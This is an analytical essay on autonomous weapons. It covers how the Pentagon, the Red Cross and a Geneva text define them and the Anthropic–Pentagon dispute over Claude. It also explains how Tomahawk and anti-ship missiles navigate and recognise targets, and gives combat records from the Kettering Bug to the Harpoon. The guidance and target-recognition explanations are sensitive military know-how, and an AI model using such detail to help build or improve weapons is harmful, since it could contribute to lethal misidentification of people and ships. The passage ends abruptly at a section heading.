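# Cruise missiles that strike without human input, and the case for armed robots as guards and police

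## What it means for a weapon to act without human input

A cruise missile is an unmanned, self-propelled weapon that flies like an aircraft to its target and destroys itself in the strike. Armed forces have fired them since the Second World War. Most steer themselves after launch, and some anti-ship types also search a stretch of sea and choose a target from the ships their sensors find. They belong to a larger family of weapons that carry out part of an attack on their own. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, trace that family back to 1916. That year the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. presented an "electric dog" that chased light, and promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the 1980s the US Army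 fielded the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy put automatic guns on its ships. Both can fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

Some people read this record as a case for armed robots on land. They argue that machines have struck targets without human input for decades, and that the world has tolerated it. A robot that fires on an intruder at a military base, or on a gunman in a school, would also strike without human input. They conclude that the robot is nothing new, and that anyone who accepts the missile has no good reason to refuse the robot.

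The phrase "without human input" can mean that nobody steers the weapon, that nobody can call it back, or that nobody chose what it hits. Nobody steers a missile on its way to a bunker, and often nobody can call it back, but a person chose the bunker.

### Who chose, how long before, and can anyone stop it

Three questions help to sort the cases: who chose the target, how long before the strike, and whether anyone can still stop it.

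To send a missile to fixed coordinates, planners choose a particular building and load its position hours or days ahead. Haystead (1992), in *Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the Tomahawk, the US Navy's land-attack cruise missile, was autonomous after launch but flew to a preset point, could do very little if somebody moved the target, and did not decide for itself whether to attack. The Navy was then considering a data link that would let an operator switch the missile to another target or correct its aim. Without such a link, nobody could stop it after launch. Because buildings don't move, the missile will probably still hit the one the planners chose, but the people inside may have changed by then.

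With an anti-ship missile that searches an area, a person decides only that a patch of sea holds enemy ships worth attacking. The missile's seeker, the sensor and computer that detect and follow a target, then selects which ship to hit, some time after launch and usually with nobody watching. By then, a ferry may have sailed into the area. Haystead also reported on a more ambitious project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a cruise missile that would search several square kilometres, perhaps for more than an hour, and release munitions at whatever targets its software recognised.

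A sentry gun is a fixed gun with sensors that detects and tracks intruders. If it only alerts a guard, who decides whether to fire, the guard chooses the target. If it fires by itself, people choose targets only through a rule set in advance, perhaps months earlier, that anyone who enters the zone is a target. A guard may still be able to stop the gun if he is watching and has time.

Of the weapons discussed here, the remote-controlled police robot looks the most like a robot but also has the most human input. An officer sees the suspect through the robot's camera, decides to use force and gives the command. The strike follows within seconds, and the officer can change his mind until it happens.

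### How the Pentagon draws the line

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This version replaced one from 2012 but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, kept the older definition of an autonomous weapon system. Such a system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous system can select and fire on targets by itself while a person watches and can step in.

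The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that US diplomats have described as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people assume it does. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the directive banned no autonomous weapon, though it did impose a demanding senior review.

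The Pentagon classifies a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous by whether the weapon or a person selects the target, regardless of who steers it or whether anyone can recall it. Most guided missiles are therefore semi-autonomous. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes on radars. A pilot fires it because he believes that there is an enemy radar ahead and that it is a lawful target. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz adds that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the radar.

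Horowitz ran the office that rewrote the directive, so he probably finds its categories sensible, but he is open about what they allow. He fairly compares such missiles with the area bombing they replaced, which was far less accurate. His example also shows how much the label depends on the pilot being right about what the seeker will find.

The limits of the category are less clear. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. The repeated "particular" suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but the department has not said how narrowly a group must be defined. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones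 arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover, and it is unclear whether the drones would be allowed to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Similarly, the same anti-ship missile looks semi-autonomous when fired at a known flotilla but autonomous when fired into an area to attack any warship there.

Whether a weapon chose its target without human input can depend on what counts as the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that image-recognition software then appeared to select a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software refined the aim, but if the target was the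 tanks, the software chose it.

Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in the decision to let it act alone. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. That conclusion is uncomfortable for guard robots, because if one can fire by itself, a change of orders or settings could be enough to move it from one category to another.

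The directive may have changed. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Secretary of War to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year. There is no public report of a finished update, so the definitions here are those of 2023. The department could have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it.

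### The Red Cross and the Geneva text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, considers a weapon autonomous if, once someone switches it on, it selects targets and uses force against them without further human involvement. Outlook India reports that, in the ICRC's account, the weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that someone set beforehand.

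This definition is close to the Pentagon's, but it is broader because it has no separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. A missile that picks one ship out of a flotilla has selected its target, in the ordinary sense of the words, whether or not an officer selected the flotilla. The broader wording reflects the worry that the person who operates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. The Red Cross considers weapons aimed at people the most serious case, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

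A third description comes from a group of government experts in Geneva, which has discussed these weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional arms. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the system's human operator, resulting in loss of life. The text is non-binding, and Horowitz and Kahn stress that the experts have characterised the weapons but not yet defined them. A campaigner told Reuters that states had diluted the document in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

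The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, required a weapon's components to form a "functionally integrated" combination. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that this phrase excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari objects that the newer wording, under which components need only "operate together", could include much more. Since capability is the test, a sensor might count simply because it could supply data for an attack. The group's chair maintained that the meaning was the same. Sari's objection looks strong for a guarded site, where fence cameras, software that sorts the alarms and a gun may all be on one network.

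The mention of loss of life cuts the other way. Read literally, it leaves out a robot that only stuns or wounds.

Here is how the four cases come out. These are readings of the wording, and no authority has ruled on them.

| Case | Pentagon | Red Cross | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to fixed coordinates | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| Anti-ship missile that searches an area | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected that ship or that particular group; otherwise autonomous | Autonomous | Covered if the strike kills |
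| Sentry gun that fires by itself | Autonomous; operator-supervised if a guard can stop it | Autonomous | Covered if it kills |
| Remote-controlled police robot | Not autonomous, and a police force is outside the directive anyway | Not autonomous | Not covered |

### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, fell out with the Pentagon over, among other things, the use of Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz and Kahn say that this happened partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant something different by that term than the Pentagon means by its own term, "autonomous weapon systems".

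The Phalanx is an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them. Under the Pentagon's definition, the gun is then an autonomous weapon system, and Horowitz says that around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The gun is "fully" autonomous if the word means that the machine selects the target, but not if it means that no human can intervene, since a sailor is standing by. Two parties could therefore misunderstand each other over a promise to keep an AI model out of fully autonomous weapons, because the promise forbids quite different things under the two meanings.

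Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. This seems right as a description, and the four cases above support it, but it does not help much with a contract, which needs a cut-off point. They also doubt that large language models such as Claude would add much to a weapon at present, because onboard software has to be narrow and testable. Militaries do use AI to recommend targets to commanders, who then decide. Horowitz and Kahn do not count those systems as weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons in any of the senses above would not cover them, although a bad recommendation can lead to the same wrong strike.

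The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over the dispute, and a US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One of these policies is that no company may be able to block the use of an AI system the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely see this policy as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

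### False alarms, misses and base rates

Definitions specify who or what selects the target, but not how often the selection is wrong. The error that matters most for an armed robot is misidentification, which means treating a person or object as a target when it is not one. Three terms from the study of detection help to describe this risk. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, a miss is a failure to detect a real target, and the base rate is the proportion of real targets among everything that a system examines.

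The base rate, or the share of real targets among everything a system checks, deserves as much attention as the quality of the software. For example, a recognition system might miss one real target in ten and raise a false alarm on one harmless object in a thousand. Among 100 ships, half of them enemy warships, it will flag about 45 warships and almost certainly none of the others. If an equally accurate system guards a gate that 100,000 people pass through in a year, ten of them attackers, it will flag about nine attackers and about 100 harmless people, so about eleven in twelve alarms will be false. Engineers can make the system raise fewer alarms, but it will then usually miss more of the attackers.

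An officer who fires a missile at a known flotilla far from merchant traffic has made it more likely, before the seeker switches on, that any ship it finds will be a valid target. A fenced strip that nobody has any business entering may offer a robot guard a similar advantage, as long as lost hikers and children stay out of it. At a school during a shooting, valid targets are rare because nearly everyone in the building is a pupil, a teacher or a police officer.

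## How a cruise missile finds its target

People make most of the decisions in a Tomahawk strike before launch. Planners on shore lay out the route from the coast to the target, including every turn, climb, dive and change of speed, and every point where the missile will check its position. They use stored terrain heights, photographs, and lists of tall obstacles and enemy defences. Software then estimates the missile's chances of crashing into the ground, getting past the defences and reaching the target. The ship or submarine adds the stretch over water and loads the whole plan into the missile.

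Much of what is public about this process comes from engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which has advised the US Navy on cruise missiles for decades. Three of them, Hatch, Luber and Walker, write in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (1992) that the Tomahawk can fly a long way by itself but "will only do what it is preprogrammed to do".

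A cruise missile follows its planned route using navigation, guidance and control, which Riedel, Hall and colleagues (2010) distinguish in *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department*. Navigation determines where the missile is, guidance sets the path from there to the target, and control keeps the missile on that path despite wind and other disturbances. A building doesn't move, so once planners have its coordinates, most of the difficulty is in navigation.

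### Why inertial navigation drifts

Inertial navigation lets a missile estimate its position without outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed and gyroscopes measure its rotation. The computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance from the launch point.

The errors also add up over time. If an accelerometer always reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, the error in position is half that figure multiplied by the square of the time in seconds. That is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten.

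Gyroscope errors usually do more harm because they distort the computer's estimate of the missile's tilt. The accelerometers also measure gravity, and the computer uses the tilt estimate to subtract it. If the estimate is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the computer counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. That alone puts the position out by about 30 metres in a minute, and the tilt error keeps growing.

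Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, measured this drift in a small, cheap sensor of the kind researchers use to track human movement. Its average error passed 150 metres after 60 seconds, mostly because of noise in the gyroscopes. Missiles carry much better instruments, which slow the drift but do not stop it. One laser gyroscope in Woodman's comparison had almost sixty times less random noise than a silicon one from the same manufacturer. But a Tomahawk flew for two to four hours, and Hatch and colleagues call accuracy after such a flight the fundamental guidance problem.

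The missile therefore checks its position against something outside itself. A Kalman filter, which grew partly out of APL's work on a 1950s missile, combines each check with the inertial estimate and gives more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. In an invented example, the inertial estimate is typically off by 300 metres and the check by 100. The filter weights each by the inverse square of its error, so the check counts nine times as much. If the two positions are 200 metres apart, the filter moves the missile's estimate 180 metres towards the check, and the typical error falls to about 95 metres. The filter also uses the gap between the two positions to estimate the instruments' faults, so the missile drifts more slowly until the next check.

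This assumes the check is about as accurate as the filter's weights imply. With the same weights, a false position from the check would move the estimate nine tenths of the way to the wrong place.

### Checking against hills and satellites

Terrain matching, or TERCOM, locates the missile by the shape of the ground below. Mapmakers store a grid of ground heights for a few patches along the route. As the missile crosses a patch, a radar altimeter measures its height above the ground, and the computer turns the readings into a profile of rises and dips. It compares this profile with the stored heights and takes the best match as the missile's position. The missile compares the positions from several patches in pairs and corrects itself only if at least one pair agrees.

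Engineers in the 1950s had tried to match radar echoes with a stored radar picture. According to Riedel and colleagues, TERCOM was more reliable because it used the height of the ground, which does not change with weather and season as the strength of an echo does. But the ground has to be fairly rough, and the strip the missile flies over cannot look too much like any other strip within the patch.

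In 1973, an A-7 aircraft carried the guidance system under its wing along the first test route, in New England. The company developing the system had estimated the chance of a false position over the first map at four in a million, using a few statistics about the terrain, chiefly its roughness. William Spohn of APL simulated flights along many paths across the same map and estimated the chance at about 50%, because some stretches of ground resembled others. On the first flight, the system got the first position wrong. In fifteen flights over the next year and a half, it got that position wrong seven times.

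This story flatters Hatch and colleagues' laboratory, but it fairly shows that a low estimated error rate means little if the model behind it leaves out the main cause of error. The company's estimate was too low by a factor of more than 100,000, apparently because its method hardly tested whether similar terrain occurred in more than one place.

Satellite positioning (GPS) removed the need for suitable hills. A GPS receiver can work out its position anywhere in the world from the timing of satellite radio signals. The Navy added one to the Tomahawk in the Block III upgrade, which began in the late 1980s. Missions could then use GPS alone, with some loss of accuracy, or combine it with scene matching and keep the accuracy of the older method. According to a 2010 account by Riedel and colleagues, TERCOM had last guided a Tomahawk on operations in 1998. But an enemy can jam GPS signals, and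 the next version, Block IV, kept both terrain and scene matching in case GPS failed.

### Scene matching step by step

Scene matching, or DSMAC, compares photographs of the ground with a stored picture. Irani and Christ describe it in detail in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994). Both worked on the system at APL, and Irani invented its later version. They rate it the most precise of the missile's three ways of checking its position and say that most attacks with a conventional warhead needed it.

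An analyst starts by choosing a scene to map from reconnaissance photographs, which may be weeks or months old by the time the missile flies. The scene needs a distinctive pattern that will still be there when the missile arrives. Shadows move during the day and vanish at night, and trees lose their leaves. Irani and Christ show an urban area with so many trees that a map made from summer photographs would probably fail in winter. Software helps the analyst forecast when a map will work. Planners later compare the map with newer photographs and replace it if the scene has changed too much.

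The planning system then reduces the photograph to a black-and-white map. It lowers the resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, then makes each pixel white if it is brighter than the average of its surroundings and black if it is darker. A grey roof comes out white among dark trees but black beside pale concrete. If the whole scene is darker on the day of the flight, the pattern should change little.

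Throwing away so much detail has two advantages. The computation needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so halving the resolution cuts it to a sixteenth. Fine detail also changes over time and seldom helps the match, whereas the broad pattern usually lasts.

Near the scene, a video camera in the missile takes a series of pictures of the ground below, using a flash at night. The computer reduces each picture, or frame, to black and white in the same way, then lays it over every possible position on the map and counts the pixels that match. About half match by chance at a wrong position, so the right one should stand out with many more matches, though rarely a full set.

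### A toy example with 16 pixels

In a simplified example, a frame has only 16 pixels and the computer accepts any position where at least 13 of them match the map. At a wrong position each pixel is like a coin toss, so there are 65,536 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 560 have exactly 13 matching pixels, 120 have 14, 16 have 15, and one has all 16. The total is 697, or about 1.1%, so if the map has 100 wrong positions, the computer will on average accept about one of them, which is far too many.

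The missile can reduce false matches by taking three frames and accepting a position only if it passes in at least two. If the frames are independent, it accepts a wrong position about 0.034% of the time, and the expected number of false matches among 100 wrong positions falls to about 0.03.

The right position has to pass the same test. If the scene has barely changed and each pixel matches 90% of the time, the computer accepts the right position in about 99% of flights. If snow or new buildings cut the match rate to 75%, it accepts the right position in only 36%. A stricter test therefore reduces false alarms (accepting a wrong position) but causes more misses (rejecting the right one).

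The original system, Block II, handled this with a method its designers called voting. The computer found the best-matching position for each of three frames in a row. It then checked whether the distances between those positions fitted the missile's measured speed, height and attitude. If at least two of the three fitted, it used the one with the best match. Otherwise, it made no correction.

In Irani's later version, Block IIA, the computer instead shifts each frame's results to allow for the missile's movement and then adds up the match counts. In the toy example, this requires 36 matches out of 48 pixels across the three frames. The expected number of false matches stays about the same, but the method finds the right position more often when the scene has changed.

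| Toy example | One frame (13 of 16) | Two of three frames (13 of 16 each) | Three frames added (36 of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false matches among 100 wrong positions | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chance of accepting the right position if pixels agree 90% of the time | 93% | 99% | over 99% |
| Chance of accepting the right position if pixels agree 75% of the time | 40% | 36% | 58% |

Adding the results from successive frames works because chance agreement at wrong positions moves towards 50% as frames accumulate, while agreement at the right position stays above 50%. Irani and Christ say that Block IIA can find the right position from a series of frames even when no single frame shows a detectable match.

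The example is much simpler than the real method. Real frames have many more pixels, which makes chance matches rarer. With 64 pixels and the same required share of matches, a wrong position would pass by chance only about once in four million tries. That figure treats pixels as independent, like coin tosses, but neighbouring patches of ground look alike and streets repeat.

Real frames are not fully independent either. When a shadow moves from one side of a building to the other, the best match is likely to move with it, and may well move the same way in every frame. The frames would then all give the same slightly wrong position. Voting would not detect this error, though it would be small, roughly the size of the shift in the shadows.

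Irani and Christ also checked some of their forecasts against test flights, with mixed results. For one scene, the model predicted that distortions in the pictures would eliminate 2% of the matching pixels on average, but the actual loss was 8%. An overestimate of a different source of error seemed to offset this. The model also assumed that a pixel would match the map at least half the time, but in some areas the pixels came out the wrong colour on every pass. Overall, the forecasts for that scene were rather cautious, but they were right partly by luck, which an analyst could not count on with an unfamiliar kind of scene.

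After one or more successful corrections, the missile flies to the stored coordinates of the target building without needing to detect the building itself.

### Seekers that home on an object

Ships move, so an anti-ship missile can't rely on stored coordinates. A ship doing 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour. If the last report of its position is that old, it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 2,400 square kilometres, which may also contain other ships. In the late 1970s the Navy tested whether reports from many sources could locate ships well enough for an anti-ship Tomahawk to attack them from hundreds of miles away. APL then wrote a manual of search patterns for the missile to fly.

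The Harpoon, a shorter-range American missile that entered service in the same decade, shows how the last stage works. It flies a planned course at very low altitude and switches on its radar near the target area. This "active" radar sends out its own signals and picks up the echoes. It searches the area the planners chose, locks on to a target when it detects one, and steers the missile towards it. The Navy wanted radar because the missile had to work in any weather.

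Locking on means only that the seeker has found an echo that stands out from its background and is following it. Even that took years of work, because waves reflect radar too. To measure how a target's echo differs from the sea's, APL engineers flew test radars over the water in a Second World War B-25 bomber, sometimes at only fifty feet.

Working out which ship produced the echo is harder. Boone and Steinberg (1988), in *Signal Processing for Missile Guidance*, considered a missile that meets several warships and must pick out the most valuable. They called the problem small, because the ships all come from a known list, but "surprisingly difficult".

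The radar seekers of the time recorded how strongly a target reflected at each distance from the missile. A ship seen end-on spans many distance steps, so this profile has some detail, but the same ship seen from the side spans only a few, and conventional recognition software did much worse. The profile also changed noticeably within seconds as the ship moved.

Boone and Steinberg trained several kinds of software, including an early neural network, on the radar profiles of a few warships. They scored each one by the average share of ships it named correctly. They wanted to count some mistakes as worse than others, but wrote that they could not yet assign suitable weights. The weights matter because a program that is right nine times in ten would get the same score whether all its mistakes were between two classes of enemy destroyer or between destroyers and ferries.

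Software that has to choose the best match from a list of warships will identify even a ferry as one of them. To prevent this, designers need a rule for when the software should answer "none of these", and they have to test that rule on ships that are not on the list.

An infrared seeker forms a picture from differences in heat. It sends out no signal of its own and shows finer detail than radar, but bad weather shortens its range. Coarse pixels, each about as large as the target, are best for detecting it, but a ship that fills one pixel shows no shape. To address this, Boone and Steinberg proposed searching each picture with filters of many sizes and shapes, loosely modelled on human vision. They expected this to work against simple backgrounds such as open sea, and suggested a further check to avoid false alarms from clouds reflected in the water.

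The computer can recognise the object by comparing the picture with a stored model, as the American LRASM and some other newer anti-ship missiles do. This resembles scene matching, but the computer has many more possibilities to try. A ship's outline changes shape as the ship turns and size as the missile approaches, while a building photographed from straight above always has much the same outline. The computer has to turn, scale and shift the model until it fits the picture or the options run out. Murphy, Rodriguez and Peterson (2013) worked on this kind of matching for ordinary photographs and radar images in *Detection and Recognition of 3-D Targets in Panchromatic and in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*. They reported promising results and spent much of their effort on making the search faster.

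Irani and Christ ran into the same problem when they lined up recorded frames with a reference photograph. Six things could vary, including the height and tilt of the camera, and trying just five values for each would have taken more than 15,000 comparisons. Every extra comparison takes time and could produce a false match by chance. In the toy example, 100 wrong positions produced about one false match. At the same rate, more than 15,000 comparisons would produce about 160.

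The Navy also had a simpler solution, which was to have a person recognise the target during the attack. In the 1980s it replaced the Harpoon's radar with an infrared camera and added a two-way radio link, creating the Standoff Land-Attack Missile, or SLAM. The operator had to work from a moving picture and had little time.

### Finding a place is not recognising an object

In scene matching, the computer finds the best fit between a picture and a stored one to calculate the missile's position. It does not identify roofs, roads or people. If planners have confused a hospital with a barracks, the missile can match every scene along the route, correct its drift perfectly and hit the hospital. If the enemy has moved his launchers overnight, it will hit the empty field. Mitzel (2018) notes in *Precision Strike Contributions Selected from the Annals of the Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest* that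 accurate missiles are useless against targets that have already left.

Finding a place is also easier, because planners can ensure that there is a correct match. They choose ground with a distinctive pattern that the missile will almost certainly fly over, so the computer only has to pick out the one correct position on the map. A seeker that searches the sea may have no real target to find, since every ship in the area could be a fishing boat or a ferry.

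Mistakes also have different consequences. If a seeker accepts the wrong ship, the missile hits that ship. When the frames disagree, a Tomahawk keeps its existing estimate and flies on, perhaps to another scene further along the route. An overcautious matching rule therefore makes the missile somewhat less accurate and occasionally causes its loss.

This weakens the argument from cruise missiles to armed guards, because the Tomahawk's accuracy mainly shows that a machine can find a place. The position of a robot at a gate is already known, and its cameras can measure where a visitor is standing. The robot's harder task is to tell whether the visitor is an attacker, which neither terrain matching nor scene matching was designed to do. Anti-ship seekers are a closer comparison, but even they look for large metal objects against the sea, and there are far fewer kinds of ships than reasons a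 person might have for approaching a gate.

Finding a place might be enough for a robot guarding a fenced strip, if everyone who enters the strip really is a valid target. The robot would only need to detect that a person had crossed the boundary.

### What a person can change in flight

The early Tomahawk was a fire-and-forget weapon. By the mid-1990s the Navy was planning a two-way link that would let people follow the missiles and redirect them. LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues built prototypes of the operator's screens to find out whether a person could handle the job (*Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, 1995).

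Under this plan, each missile reports its condition during flight. The operator sees which missiles are heading for which aim points and how many each aim point needs. If a missile fails, the software ranks the options for replacing it, and the operator can divert another missile or order the launch of a spare. Near the end of its flight, a missile may also send back a single infrared picture, which helps the operator judge the damage earlier missiles have done.

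The Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. A controller can use it to redirect the missile in flight, either to another target stored before launch or to new coordinates, which was impossible with the early Tomahawk. The missile still finds its target by flying to a position, and a person still has to know what is there.

The link also helps prevent a wrong strike only if someone learns in time that the strike would be wrong. The 1995 prototype was not designed with that in mind. As long as the strike went to plan, the screen stayed green and blue and the operator had nothing to do. Yellow and red warnings appeared when something departed from the plan, and in the first version the operator had to act when a missile failed. A bus stopping outside the target would not count as a departure from the plan, so word of it would have to come from a drone,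 a satellite or someone on the ground.

LoPresto and colleagues also worried that if the map showed both the current state of the strike and the software's recommended changes, operators might mistake one for the other, so the designers put the recommendations in separate windows. Their prototypes show what they wanted the system to do, but it would take experiments on human supervision to find out how well a tired officer would use it with many missiles in the air.

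### Where the design papers stop

The engineers who wrote these papers built or improved the systems they describe, and are proud of them. That is no reason to distrust their explanations, which are detailed and sometimes frank about failures. But they mostly measure success by how close the missile came to the point it was aimed at.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, APL prepared a briefing to persuade senior officials that the Tomahawk was ready. It was World Series time, so the engineers drew the hits from test flights on a baseball field, with the pitcher's mound as the aim point. Test firings in 1989 and 1990 had also succeeded almost 100% of the time. The tests were good evidence that the missile could reach coordinates that planners had chosen and prepared for, but not that planners would choose the right coordinates in a war.

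Many of the targets in Iraq lay in cities, and officials asked repeatedly about civilian casualties. APL responded with a method for calculating the probability that a missile would stay within a safe distance of its aim point, and staffs used it when approving targets. The method accounts for the danger that a missile will go astray and hit the building next door, but it cannot account for people whom nobody expected to be inside the target building.

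There is even less public evidence about seekers. Boone and Steinberg drew no firm conclusions about which software was best, because they had tested it on only a handful of ships and had not finished tuning it. All the ships they mention using were warships, so their figures don't show how often the software would have mistaken a merchant ship for one of them. They also had no way to estimate how many merchant ships a missile would meet.

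## What tests and combat show, from the V-1 to LRASM

The first flying bombs mostly crashed. In 1918 a team under the American inventor Charles Kettering built a small unmanned biplane for the US Army, later called the Kettering Bug. As it flew, a propeller turned a counter like those used in cash registers. After a set number of turns, the mechanism cut the engine and folded the wings, and the bomb fell on whatever lay below. People chose the town, the heading and the distance, and the machine held its course and measured how far it had flown.

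*The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985) counts seven successes in 24 unmanned test flights of the Bug. A similar Navy weapon had one success in twelve. On one flight in October 1918, the Bug flew in wide circles for 45 minutes and came down more than 20 miles from its launch point. The officer in charge watched the flight and still ordered 75 more Bugs, and his general compared the weapon with the invention of gunpowder. Ten of the last fourteen flights failed, but the officer who ran them left that out of his report and recommended better engines and a catapult.

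The Army soon had to decide what counted as a hit without human input. In 1921 it promised the aircraft builder Lawrence Sperry a bonus if his automatic aircraft could hit a target once in twelve attempts at 30 miles, with more money for further hits and longer distances. The automatic controls had problems, so Sperry steered by radio from a second aircraft about a mile and a half away. The Army credited him with two hits at 30 miles, three at 60 and one at 90. Sperry got $20,000, although one official objected that the contract said nothing about radio control and that a bomb offers little advantage if it needs a manned aircraft beside it nearly all the way to the target.

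British flying bombs of the 1920s flew further. One covered 112 miles in 1927 and landed five miles from its target. According to Werrell, the Royal Air Force concluded from its tests that such weapons could attack only area targets at ranges beyond 100 miles.

### The V-1

From June 1944, Germany fired the V-1 at London. This small jet-powered flying bomb steered by gyroscopes and a compass and, like the Bug, used a propeller and a counter to measure how far it had flown. At a set distance, it dived. The Germans aimed at Tower Bridge but could expect to miss it by miles, so the target was in effect the whole city.

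Germany launched roughly 10,500 V-1s against Britain. About 2,400, or 23%, reached the London area, and the V-1s killed more than 6,000 people. British fighters, guns and balloons brought down around 4,000, while others crashed or strayed. The 23% therefore depends on the defences as well as the guidance, and it counts any bomb that fell anywhere in the London area. Almost none hit Tower Bridge, the aiming point.

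The Germans also struggled to learn where the bombs were landing, which made it hard to correct their aim. British intelligence controlled the agents the Germans relied on and had them send misleading reports, which encouraged the launch crews to keep aiming short.

In the Pacific that autumn, the US Navy kept a person in control of its explosive drones until the end of each flight, with operators in a second aircraft steering them by television. According to Werrell, 29 of 46 drones reached their targets. Mechanical faults stopped nine, television faults five and Japanese gunfire three. The drones' 63% is much higher than the V-1's 23%, but the Navy tried them in a minor area of the war, against far weaker defences than London's.

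### Mace, and a missile that checks its own position

After the war, the US Air Force's Matador missile relied on ground controllers, who tracked it by radar and sent it corrections. This limited its range and gave an enemy a signal to jam. Its successor, the Mace, carried a strip of radar pictures of its route and compared them with the radar echoes from the ground. The Air Force stationed nuclear-armed Maces in West Germany from 1959.

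The Mace corrected its own course, a job controllers had done before, but planners still chose the target. For its map matching, they needed a radar map of the whole route, much of it over countries where American aircraft could not safely fly to make one. A later version used inertial navigation instead. Nobody fired a Mace in war, so its record consists entirely of tests. An error of some hundreds of metres would have mattered much less with a nuclear warhead than with a conventional one.

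### Missiles that pick out a ship

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats in Port Said harbour fired Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, which was patrolling offshore. The ship sank and 47 of her crew died. It was the first time missiles fired from boats had sunk a warship.

The Styx flew towards its target on autopilot, then switched on a radar and homed in on an echo. The boat's crew chose which ship to attack, but the missile's radar selected the echo to follow. If the target was a lone destroyer on open water, that echo very likely came from it.

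Six years later, in the war of October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired around fifty Styx missiles at Israeli missile boats and hit none. The missile had changed far less than the Israeli defences, which now included jamming the radars and firing chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false echoes. The hit rate fell from at least three in four in the record up to 1967 to zero in the 1973 war.

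France's Exocet became famous in the Falklands War of 1982. An Argentine pilot picked up a ship on his aircraft's radar, passed its position to the missile, fired and turned for home. Argentina fired all five of the air-launched Exocets it had, and Britain lost two ships, the destroyer *Sheffield* and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies. The pilots who hit the *Atlantic Conveyor* had hoped to hit an aircraft carrier. They chose a radar contact among a group of ships, and after launch, decoys and the missile's seeker affected which ship was hit.

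The American Harpoon, which works on much the same principle, sank or damaged Libyan vessels in 1986 and Iranian ones in 1988. The 1988 fighting took place among tankers, fishing boats and neutral warships in the Persian Gulf, and American aircrew went to look at suspicious ships before anyone fired on them. One suspected Iranian frigate turned out to be a Soviet destroyer. The Harpoon's record of hits is therefore partly due to the aircrew, who made sure that the only ships it could find were the right ones.

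### Why the Navy gave up the anti-ship Tomahawk

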